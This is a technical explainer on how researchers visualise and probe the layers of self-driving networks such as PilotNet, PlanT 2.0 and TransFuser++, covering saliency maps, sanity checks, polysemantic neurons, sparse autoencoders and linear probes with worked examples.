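# Visualising what the layers of a self-driving network encode: object category, size, distance and speed

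## What the layers of a driving network are, and what it means for them to encode something

A self-driving network is a neural network that turns what a car's sensors record into a steering command or a planned path for the next few seconds. It does this in several stages of arithmetic, called layers. Each layer takes numbers from the stage before, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes new numbers on. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is right, without anyone assigning a particular intermediate number to the distance of the car in front or to the category "lorry". Whatever the intermediate numbers come to represent is a by-product of training. Researchers visualise the layers to find out whether these numbers encode an object's category, apparent size, distance or speed.

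### One camera frame through PilotNet

NVIDIA's PilotNet, which steered a real car from a single front-facing camera, is small enough to follow from input to output. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described the design, and a follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017), called it PilotNet.

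Each frame enters the network as an image 66 pixels high and 200 wide, split into one plane of brightness and two of colour. The first layer rescales these values by a rule that does not change during training. The next layer, the first convolutional one, has 24 filters, each with a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each of the three planes. The layer slides each filter across the image two pixels at a time, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A non-linear step normally follows, because without one the whole stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The result at each position is a number called an activation, which is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern.

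Each of these learned detectors is called a channel, and the grid of its activations over the image is its feature map. The first convolutional layer produces 24 feature maps, each 31 cells high and 98 wide. The next layer takes those 24 maps as input and runs 36 filters over them, and later layers work the same way. The sizes below follow the diagram in Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, and the activation counts come from multiplying those sizes.

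| Stage | Filter and step | Output (channels × height × width) | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and normalisation | none | 3 × 66 × 200 | 39,600 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 24 × 31 × 98 | 72,912 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 36 × 14 × 47 | 23,688 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, step 2 | 48 × 5 × 22 | 5,280 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 64 × 3 × 20 | 3,840 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, step 1 | 64 × 1 × 18 | 1,152 |
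| Fully connected 1 | all inputs | no grid | 100 |
| Fully connected 2 | all inputs | no grid | 50 |
| Fully connected 3 | all inputs | no grid | 10 |
| Output | all inputs | no grid | 1 |

(The diagram labels the flattened output of the last convolution "1164 neurons", although 64 × 18 is 1,152. An extra learned layer of that size would need over 1.3 million weights on its own, and the whole network has about 250 thousand parameters, so the label is probably a slip.)

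As the grid shrinks, each cell covers more of the picture. An activation in the first convolutional layer depends on a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. Working back through the filter sizes, one in the fifth depends on a 61 × 61 patch, nearly the full height of the frame. The fifth layer has only 18 positions, in a single row. An object's left-right position in the frame can still correspond to a position in that row. Its height in the frame, which on a flat road is related to its distance, can only be encoded, if at all, in which channels are active and how strongly. This is one reason a drawing of a layer may not show a quantity that the layer still encodes.

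The activations in the fully connected layers have no positions, because each one is a weighted combination of everything in the layer before. The last number is the steering command, written as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. Negative values steer left, positive values steer right, and zero means driving straight, where *r* would be infinite. The designers meant the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected ones to act as a controller, but Bojarski and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the two. So there is no layer where perception is known to be finished and where one could expect to find an orderly list of what is on the road. Each layer holds an intermediate representation, meaning all the activations of that layer taken together.

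By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of human driving. They kept only stretches where the driver stayed in lane, sampled the video at ten frames a second, and paired each frame with the driver's steering at that moment. To teach the network to recover from mistakes, they added shifted and rotated views, each with a steering value that would bring the car back to the correct position within two seconds. Training minimised the mean squared error, the average of (predicted 1/*r* − target 1/*r*)² over the frames, where 1/*r* is the steering value. Steering was the only target, and no frame was labelled with a box around a car, a category name or a distance. Even so, the outline of an unpaved road was visible in the feature maps of the first two convolutional layers.

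This version of PilotNet steered the car but did not control its speed. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* reports that the car's adaptive cruise control handled speed in the first road tests. Each steering decision used only the current frame, according to a reply in the forum thread for NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. A single still image holds very little evidence of how fast anything in it is moving, so the network probably encodes little about the speed of other cars.

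### Networks fed with objects, and networks with a language model inside

Some planners take a list of nearby road users as input instead of an image. The list comes from a simulator or a separate perception system. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) describes each vehicle with six numbers: speed, two coordinates relative to the ego vehicle (the car that the network drives), orientation, width and length. A linear projection turns these numbers into a longer vector, called a token, and a transformer processes all the tokens together. Each layer of the transformer is one round of attention, which updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. A "position" in this network is a token, so it corresponds to an object rather than a place in an image. The successor, PlanT 2.0, has eight layers with 512 activations per token. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi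 and Gozalvez, 2026) lists its tokens: one for each object, one for a map of the road layout, one each for the speed limit and the route, and further tokens that become the points of the planned path. These planners have no feature map to draw, but a researcher can examine the token for a particular car directly.

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and produce text. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) also produce driving actions. These models usually have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a projector converts those tokens into a format the language model accepts, and the layers of the language model mix image tokens with text tokens. A position may be a patch of the image, a patch in one frame of a short video, or a fragment of a word. A label such as "layer 12" is unclear unless it also names the part of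 the model. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of six of these models, tests for speed both at the exit of the vision encoder and inside the language model, and finds that where speed becomes easy to read varies by model.

The field is moving towards end-to-end systems. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines these as fully differentiable programs that take raw sensor data and produce a plan or control actions, so the whole system can learn from errors in the final plan. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade-long shift to such systems from pipelines of hand-built modules, cites Wayve as a company deploying them on public streets, and counts VLAs among the recent advances. It is harder to say how far VLAs have reached production cars, since companies publish little about what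 they run. The newer camera networks also differ internally from PilotNet. In the one that Gagvani and colleagues built, a pretrained transformer encodes the image, and a single token of 384 numbers collects information from the image tokens over four layers before the network proposes and scores trajectories. That token combines evidence about the road with the car's own past motion, so it is the natural thing to inspect.

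Planners that take a list of objects as input are now used mainly for research, because their input is easy to edit. Deleting a pedestrian from the list takes one line of code, which is much less work than removing her convincingly from a camera image.

### A pedestrian ahead

Suppose a pedestrian stands in the road, and a picture of a middle layer has a bright patch in one feature map where she is. Saying that the layer "encodes" the pedestrian could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

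Saying that a layer encodes whether there is a pedestrian could mean that some procedure, however elaborate, can work this out from the layer's activations. This is a weak claim, because it already holds for the raw pixels. A layer that computes its output only from the layer before can lose information about the pedestrian but cannot add any, so by this standard no such layer could be better than the camera image.

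Saying that a layer encodes something could mean that a linear rule can read it from the layer's activations. Such a rule multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the rule reports a pedestrian whenever *w*·*h* + *b* > 0. A rule of this form works poorly on pixels, because pedestrians wear dark or light coats and stand on the left or the right, and no single weighting of pixel brightness can detect them all. If the same kind of rule succeeds on a middle layer, the layers up to that point have converted those different appearances into activations that share a pattern the rule can detect. Researchers test for this with linear probing, which means fitting the rule to a frozen layer and trying it on new scenes. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*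 (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also fits the rule to the raw input and subtracts that score from the layer's score. This is the right precaution for planners that take objects as input. PlanT 2.0, for example, receives a pedestrian as an object whose class is already "pedestrian", so reading that category from its first layer would only recover what the network was given.

Or it could mean that the network uses the information to drive, so that altering it inside the network changes the steering or the planned path. Neither of the other two claims establishes this. PilotNet gives reason for doubt, because it outputs only steering and its training frames show a driver keeping to the lane. In that first test car, the cruise control or the safety driver would have braked for a pedestrian. Pedestrians tend to appear near kerbs and parked cars, which matter for keeping to a lane, so a linear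 rule might pick out frames with pedestrians from activations that respond to the kerb. Later layers might give the pedestrians themselves no weight.

Settling the matter requires an intervention, a deliberate change made to observe its effects. The crudest kind changes the input. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez delete one object at a time from PlanT 2.0's list and count the object as relevant if the planned speed changes by more than 2.0 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 m on average. The thresholds are that high because listing the same objects in a different order can shift the plan by nearly as much. This test can show that a pedestrian affects the driving, but not through which layer.

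Any information the network uses must be present in its layers, but it need not be linearly readable, because later layers are non-linear and can extract what a weighted sum misses. A linear probe's failure to detect a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the car will not stop for one.

### Why the labels do not settle it

A network trained to copy a human driver who slowed for pedestrians need not track pedestrians or their distance, because training compares only outputs. Any internal quantity that gives the right path on the training scenes earns the same score, whether or not the driver relied on it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light. For many frames in a row, the car's speed is zero and the correct action is to brake, so a network that receives the speed as an input can learn to brake because the car is stationary. This rule fits nearly every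 frame but fails when the light turns green. The literature calls this causal confusion.

PlanT 2.0 is a clearer example, because the quantities behind its labels are known exactly. Its teacher was PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator that calculates its target speed from the distance to the object ahead and the relative speed. If any labels could force a network to track those two quantities, these should have. But when Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, altered the scenes by hand, they found that the network relied on other cues. With roadworks ahead, the planned path swerved around the traffic cones, but when they removed the cones and left the warning sign, the path continued as if the road were clear. When they turned the ego vehicle by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to overtake, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving despite oncoming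 traffic. The teacher had pulled out only when the way was clear, so the network had learned to treat the car's own angle as a sign that it was safe to go.

They also tested a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own current speed, and as they raised the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They think the network uses the speed limit as a stand-in for the car's speed, and so for its braking distance. The network plainly responds to the pedestrian, but it would be wrong to conclude from its stopping that it works out a safe stopping distance from the car's speed. In ordinary training scenes, where cars drive at about the limit, it would be hard to tell whether a network was using the limit or the car's actual speed.

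None of this was obvious from the network's results. PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a standard set of short simulated routes, while its teacher scored 97.0. Scores on recorded driving can mislead even more, because the network's plan never affects what happens next. Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier findings that the car's own past motion is enough to do well on some of these benchmarks, without any view of the road.

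Developers have the most immediate use for seeing what a network encodes. Bojarski and colleagues examined PilotNet's layers to improve the system and to build trust that it uses the right cues. A developer who learns that a planner responds to cones but not to signs knows what data to collect next. A safety driver's need is narrower and more urgent. NVIDIA's test car had a monitor that highlighted the image regions with the most influence on steering, but a highlight doesn't show the driver whether the network has detected the woman at the kerb and will act on it. An assessor who must decide whether a car may go on the road has a harder task than either, with only a limited number of test drives as evidence and no say in the training data. If a planner stops for pedestrians in every test because the test routes resemble its training routes, its test record will look the same as that of a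 planner that measures distance and speed.

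## Drawing what a layer responds to

The most direct way to inspect a layer is to run one image through the network and display each of the layer's feature maps as a small picture. Each activation appears as a shade of grey or a colour on a heat scale, with brighter cells marking larger activations. Maps from deeper layers are harder to read. PilotNet's fifth convolutional layer, for example, produces 64 strips, each one cell high, in which hardly anyone could recognise a road.

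The choice of scale for the shading affects what a viewer sees. If the program scales each map to its own range, a channel whose activations run from 0 to 0.01 looks as vivid as one whose activations run from 0 to 50. A common scale for the whole layer avoids this but leaves the weaker channels almost black.

### Two early displays

Bojarski and colleagues compared maps of two PilotNet layers for an unpaved road and for a forest. The first maps showed the outline of the road, while the forest maps looked mostly like noise. The researchers concluded that the network found nothing useful in the forest and that it had learned to detect road features on its own.

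The maps support a weaker conclusion than that. Each activation in the second layer depends on a patch of only 13 × 13 pixels, which is large enough for a short stretch of edge or a change of texture. The viewer joins these into the outline of a road. A forest is full of short edges running in every direction, so almost any set of edge-detecting filters would produce clutter there and a clean outline on a dirt track. Running the same two images through the untrained network would have been a useful comparison, but the figures do not include one.

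*Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (Samak, Samak and Kandhasamy, 2020) shows what every convolutional layer responded to in three small networks. The networks shared a design with three convolutional layers and 14,065 learned parameters, and each imitated human driving on a different simulated course. The drawings for each network were made from one training image picked at random. The network trained on an easy race track responded mainly to the road's boundaries and moderately to lane markings. The one trained on a winding mountain road responded clearly to solid lane lines and weakly to dashed ones. The third, which had learned to steer around traffic cones, responded very strongly to the cones and only mildly to lane markings.

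Because the networks share a design, differences between the maps could come from what each network learned, but they could also come from the images, which differ too. The easy track had no cones, so its network had none to respond to. Showing the cone image to all three networks would have separated the effect of training from the effect of the image. Samak and colleagues also observed that in every scenario bright cells tended to mark places where the car could not drive, or their borders. If so, a cone and a grass verge might light up the same channel for the same reason, and the brightness would not distinguish between them.

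### VisualBackProp, worked by hand

PilotNet's five convolutional layers have 236 feature maps, too many to watch from a moving car. In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) described a way to merge them into a single saliency map, an overlay that marks the parts of the image estimated to influence the output most. They reasoned that deep layers keep mostly relevant information but at low resolution, while shallow layers have higher resolution but include much irrelevant information. The method therefore uses the deep maps to filter the shallow ones.

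The method takes the activations after each layer's non-linear step, here a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It averages each layer's feature maps into one map. It then enlarges the deepest averaged map to the size of the previous layer's map and multiplies the two cell by cell. It enlarges the product and repeats these steps until the map reaches the size of the input image. Finally, it rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

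A toy network with two layers illustrates the effect. The shallow layer produces 4 × 4 maps. The deep layer has two channels and 2 × 2 filters that move two cells at a time, so it produces 2 × 2 maps, and each deep cell covers one 2 × 2 block of the shallow grid. The first channel has activations 0 and 4 in its top row and 0 and 2 in its bottom row. The second has 0 and 2 in its top row and zeros in its bottom row. Averaging the two channels gives 0 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 1 in the bottom row. The enlarging step reverses the filter's movement with every weight set to 1, which here copies each average into the four cells of its block.

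| Grid row | Shallow average | Deep average, enlarged | Product | Product ÷ 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0.50 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 1.00, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0.67, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.83, 0 |

The left-hand column of the shallow map disappears because the deep average is zero there. The line down the right half remains, and its brightest cell is in the second row. The shallow activation is only 2 there, compared with 5 at the bottom, but the deep average is higher. In PilotNet, the same procedure goes from a strip of 1 × 18 cells through four larger grids to the 66 × 200 image. Neighbouring filter positions overlap in that network, so the enlarging step adds their values where they overlap.

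Averaging hides which channels were active. The 3 in the toy example came from activations of 4 and 2, but 6 and 0 would have given the same mask. If one channel responded to vehicles and the other to kerbs, the overlay would not show whether the layer had detected a vehicle or a kerb.

VisualBackProp also leaves out most of the network's weights. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues define a pixel's true contribution by following every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer. Along each path, they multiply the pixel's value by a factor *w* · *a* / (*a* + *b*) for each connection, where *w* is the connection's weight, *a* the activation it leads to and *b* the bias there. They then add up the results for all the paths. VisualBackProp multiplies only the activations *a*. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small when filters are small, and leave it to later work to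 establish whether the two quantities rank pixels in nearly the same order. Both quantities stop at the last convolutional layer, so a mask could mark a region that the fully connected layers then multiply by weights close to zero.

In return, the method is fast. On a laptop graphics card it took 2.0 milliseconds per mask, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) took 24.6. LRP starts from the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, according to how much each contributed. PilotNet ran at 30 frames a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds per frame, so LRP would have used most of that time on the same card. The team judged the two methods' masks very similar by eye, but acknowledged that no standard measure of such pictures existed.

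They tried both methods on steering networks trained with about 190,000 frames of recorded driving. During training, the masks gradually settled on the lane markings. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking vanished and the highlight moved to the right one. The masks mostly left out painted lines across the road, which don't help with steering. In another scene, they marked other cars and missed the lane markings.

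### Shifting the marked pixels

Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues tested whether the regions that VisualBackProp marks control PilotNet's steering. They selected the pixels where the mask exceeded a threshold and widened those regions by 30 pixels, because activations in deep layers depend on large patches of the image. This divided each image into a marked part and a remainder. They then slid only the marked part, only the remainder, or the whole image sideways. They fed each altered image to PilotNet and took the median change in the steering value over 200 images.

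Shifting the marked part of the image changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the rest had a much smaller effect. This intervention on the input is good evidence that, on a typical frame, most of what determines the steering lies in or near the marked regions.

The precision of that claim depends on the widening. If the 30 pixels are pixels of the 66 × 200 input, a single marked pixel grows into a 61 × 61 square, nearly the full height of the frame and almost a third of its width. A few marked spots would then cover much of the picture, and moving that much of any picture would probably change the steering. The team did not report how much of the frame the widened regions covered, or what happened when they moved a randomly chosen region of the same size. A median over 200 frames can also hide a minority in which something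 outside the mask mattered, and those frames might be the most important for safety.

The test does not show whether the network encodes object category. Suppose the mask marks the lower edge of a parked car and the steering follows when that edge moves. The steering would follow whether the network represents a car or just a dark boundary to the right of the lane. Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues reported that the mask picked out a partly hidden construction vehicle, of a kind that to their knowledge was never in the training data, and they took this as a sign of learning. But the mask would also pick out the vehicle if the network responded to whatever borders the drivable road and did not represent vehicles as a category. To test for category, they would have had to replace the car with a hedge of the same outline.

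The test also can't show anything about distance, because every shift was sideways and changed neither an object's size nor its height in the frame. It can't show anything about the speed of other cars either, since shifting the pixels of a still image doesn't add motion.

### The sanity checks

An overlay can look convincing even when the network behind it has learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps barely differ in these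 comparisons, the method cannot help explain what the network learned.

The tests used image classifiers. The plain gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly, passed. So did Grad-CAM, which adds up the last convolutional layer's maps, weighted by their influence on that score. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation with the original map, taking sign into account, fell to zero almost at once.

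Adebayo and colleagues traced part of this to the structure of convolutional networks. They took one layer with a single random 3 × 3 filter, applied a ReLU and summed the result. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights whose neighbouring positions are active. In a flat area of the image, all nine positions are usually in the same state, so the sum stays the same. At an edge, only some are active, so the sum changes and the edge appears in the map, even though the filter has learned nothing. Nie and colleagues had likewise found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This strengthens the doubt about PilotNet's unpaved road, since untrained filters would also show roughly the same visible road edge in an early layer.

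VisualBackProp was not among the methods they tested, but part of the result follows from how it works. The first layers to be randomised would be PilotNet's fully connected ones, which VisualBackProp does not use, so the steering would become random while the mask stayed unchanged. Randomising the convolutional layers would change the mask, but only an experiment could show by how much. There is some evidence that learned filters shape the mask, because the masks developed during training and a plain edge detector would mark a line across the road as strongly as a lane line.

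*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) accepts the sanity checks and modifies the methods that struggle with them. In its experiments, LRP maps still showed a bird's structure after several blocks of weights had been randomised, while maps from a modified version of LRP lost most of it. This matters for VisualBackProp because its developers had treated similarity to LRP as a sign of quality. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, but also that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. A method may therefore fail partly because of how the test is done.

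The tests have nevertheless become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them from classifiers to networks that locate objects, which are closer to what a car needs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, includes both among the ways to evaluate a saliency method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the weight test to support its own maps. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map that changes when the weights change can still mark the wrong pixels. A test like NVIDIA's pixel shift is therefore still worth doing.

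### Channels, directions and sparse autoencoders

An overlay that averages every channel cannot separate a car from a kerb, so showing what a layer distinguishes requires drawing something more specific. The obvious choice is a single channel, because the network already computes it and no further training is needed.

A network may encode a feature in a combination of channels rather than in a single one. Suppose one channel's activation is *c* + *k* and another's is *c* − *k*, where *c* is the strength of the evidence for a car and *k* that for a kerb. Each channel mixes the two, but their sum is 2*c* and the first minus the second is 2*k*. A fixed weighted sum of channels like these is called a direction, and it can be drawn as a map, just as a channel can, by computing the sum at every position.

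Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. (In a convolutional network, "neuron" in this literature usually means a channel.) One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", for example, and 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". When two concepts occur together, their patterns add up and may be confused with the pattern for a third. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic even when a network has no more concepts than neurons. The car and kerb example shows this, with two concepts on two channels.

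If there are more concepts than channels, adding and subtracting channels by hand will not find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find them. It takes the layer's activations *h* at one position and computes a much longer list *f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁), perhaps 512 numbers for a layer of 64 channels. From that list it computes an approximation of the original activations, *ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂. Training minimises ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the approximation, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. After training, most entries are zero for any given input. Each entry is called a feature and ideally represents one concept. Drawing *f*ᵢ at every position gives a map of that feature.

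Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that sparse autoencoders rebuild activations accurately but consistently fail to remove polysemanticity. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, has questioned whether single directions are the right target. TechTalks' *Why Goodfire’s block-sparse featurizers are a breakthrough in AI interpretability* (2026) reports that the company's method recovers visual concepts as small groups of directions, typically spanning two to four dimensions. A picture of one direction would show only part of such a concept.

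### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented it as responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such examples persuaded many researchers that studying single neurons was a poor way to find out what a network encodes. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata withdrew that reading of the neuron in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that most neurons are interpretable and that weak tools and flawed architectures made them look otherwise.

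He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that both objects share. It also responds to fox faces and the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. He retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same training data. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, whereas he had earlier found almost none that were. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, 7% have two related functions and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

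These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata notes, and on how far into the weak activations one looks. His team's 2023 project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A recheck of GPT-2 XL, the language model from the 2023 project, offers a closer one. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. That is still a large change, though better tools and a looser standard could both have contributed to it.

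Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does will ever guarantee a complete understanding. Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* (2026) reports. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the technical companion paper has not yet appeared. His strongest evidence is the retrained image model, because he changed only the architecture and the neurons became clearer. The language-model audit is weaker evidence because its result depends on how a single-meaning neuron is defined.

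None of this evidence comes from a driving network. If Cammarata is right, the channels in a network as small as PilotNet should be interpretable but respond to broad categories. He found that when a network has less capacity, its neurons cover coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for all kinds of car. A steering network with 64 channels in its last convolutional layer might have an even broader channel that responds to anything solid at the right-hand edge of the lane, such as a parked car, a hedge or a kerb.

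For someone looking for object categories, the two sides of the dispute are closer than they seem. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, in Head Topics, reports that a 30 October revision to the essay clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. Whether that counts as two concepts or one V shape, a bright patch over a car in the neuron's feature map does not show that the network has a category for cars. The researcher would have to test the channel on many labelled frames, including hedges and cones with a similar outline, and see which ones don't activate it.

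## Colouring a layer by object category

A layer's activations are numbers, so someone must choose a rule for turning them into colours. A rule fitted to labelled images can show only the categories in those labels, but without labels the colours have no predefined meaning. Some rules also have many learned weights, so the rule, and not just the layer, may help recognise the object that appears in the picture.

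### Read-out heads in TransFuser++

A read-out head is a small network that engineers attach to a layer and train together with the main network, to turn the layer's activations into output that people can read. TransFuser++, which drives in the CARLA simulator, has four. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) introduced it as an improved version of the network from *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022).

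The network has two branches. One processes the image from a front camera, and the other processes laser (LiDAR) measurements arranged as a top-down grid of 256 × 256 cells covering 64 × 64 metres around the car. Transformers exchange information between the branches, so the top-down features also contain evidence from the camera. Each head reads the features of one branch.

| Head | Branch it reads | What it draws | Categories in its labels |
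|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Camera | Distance at each image pixel | None |
| Image categories | Camera | Category at each image pixel | Unlabelled, road, pavement, lane marking, traffic light, vehicle, pedestrian |
| Top-down map | Top-down | Category of each patch of ground | Eleven, including vehicle, pedestrian, two kinds of lane marking, and stop lines at green, yellow and red lights |
| Boxes | Top-down | Outline of each object from above | Vehicle, pedestrian, stop sign, red or yellow light |

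During training, the simulator supplies the correct version of all four pictures. Training adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in both the pictures and the driving, so the layers learn to encode the information the heads use. A clear picture from a head therefore shows that this training worked, but not what the network would have learned from driving alone. The heads are also non-linear, so even when a head draws a car sharply, a linear rule might not be able to read "vehicle" from the same layer.

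The planner, the part of the network that chooses a path and a target speed, uses the top-down branch's features, the car's own speed and the next point on the route. The features are on a coarse grid of 8 × 8 cells, each covering about 8 × 8 metres of ground. The planner does not receive any of the four pictures, so removing the heads after training would leave its output unchanged.

One head does affect the driving, but only for stop signs, through a rule that the team wrote by hand. In CARLA, a car must stop on a marking on the road, and the bonnet hides that marking from the camera once the car is over it. The network often slowed for the sign and then drove off. Jaeger and colleagues explain in their appendix that, in the final version, the controller stores the last stop-sign box and brakes when the car is on it. Failures to stop fell from 1.35 to 0.26 per kilometre.

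### An accurate map beside a wrong plan

Jaeger and colleagues show an example of the original TransFuser at a turn, at night, in a town it had not trained on. Its top-down map follows the street quite accurately, but its planned path cuts towards the next route point and into the opposing lane.

They suspected the step between the features and the planner, where TransFuser averaged its features over all positions and so discarded most of the information about where things are. When they replaced the averaging with an attention mechanism that keeps positions, the share of the route that the car completed rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell by about half. Because the head had access to the full grid, the map had shown more than the planner could easily use from the averaged features.

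That explanation turned out to be incomplete. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that TransFuser++ still steered aggressively towards a route point in the next lane and ignored hazards, even in clear weather and light traffic. They blamed the route point's late entry into the network, through a small module with 64 hidden units. Removing that module and giving the route point to the planner alongside the scene features raised the driving score from 34 to 41 on a set of long routes. (The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction.) A category map would not have revealed this fault, which lay in layers after those that feed the heads.

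Another experiment by Jaeger and colleagues tests whether features that are good for producing the pictures are also good for driving. They first trained the two branches only on the four pictures. When they then trained everything together, the driving score was 54. When they instead froze the branches and trained only the planner, the score was 44, and collisions with vehicles rose from 0.79 to 1.21 per kilometre. Driving probably depends on details that the pictures leave out, although a larger planner might have extracted more from the frozen features.

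Newer systems keep the basic arrangement. *DiffVLA++* (2025) follows TransFuser's design, with one top-down feature map of 128 × 128 cells feeding separate heads for boxes, categories and the car's own trajectory. TransFuser v6, the successor to TransFuser++ in *LEAD*, also has a planner that attends to shared top-down features. In its radar version, the planner also receives separate features for individual objects, which bypass the layers that merge the camera and LiDAR. A map decoded from the top-down grid would therefore miss anything the planner gets only from radar.

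Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a robotaxi model whose parts pass learned activations to one another. The model also produces compact descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) places "objects" and "sensor embeddings" under one label, which suggests that later stages receive both. If so, a picture of the detected objects would show only part of what those stages use.

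### A linear classifier at every position

To colour a layer without retraining the network, a researcher can fit a linear probe that classifies each position in the layer by object category. The probe has one list of weights per category and applies the same lists at every position. Each position takes the colour of the category with the highest score. Fitting the probe requires the layer's activations on many frames and a category label for every position in them.

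Suppose a layer has three channels, and at one position their activations are 2, 0.5 and 1. The researcher has fitted weights for two categories, vehicle (blue) and road (grey), and all the constants are zero.

| Category | Weights | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1.5, −1, 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Road | −0.5, 2, 1 | −1 + 1 + 1 | 1.0 |

Vehicle has the higher score, so the position turns blue. The usual way to express confidence is to raise *e* to the power of each score and divide each result by their sum. The confidence for vehicle is *e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*¹), or 88%.

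Now suppose the object at that position is a pedestrian. The classifier could not colour it as one, because its labels included only vehicles and road. The researcher adds a pedestrian category, shown in red, with fitted weights of 1, 1 and 2. Its score is 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5, so the position changes from blue to red. The new shares are 80% for pedestrian, 18% for vehicle and 2% for road. In practice, refitting with a third category would also shift the first two sets of weights. The network itself has not changed, and the earlier 88% meant only that the position looked more like a vehicle than like road.

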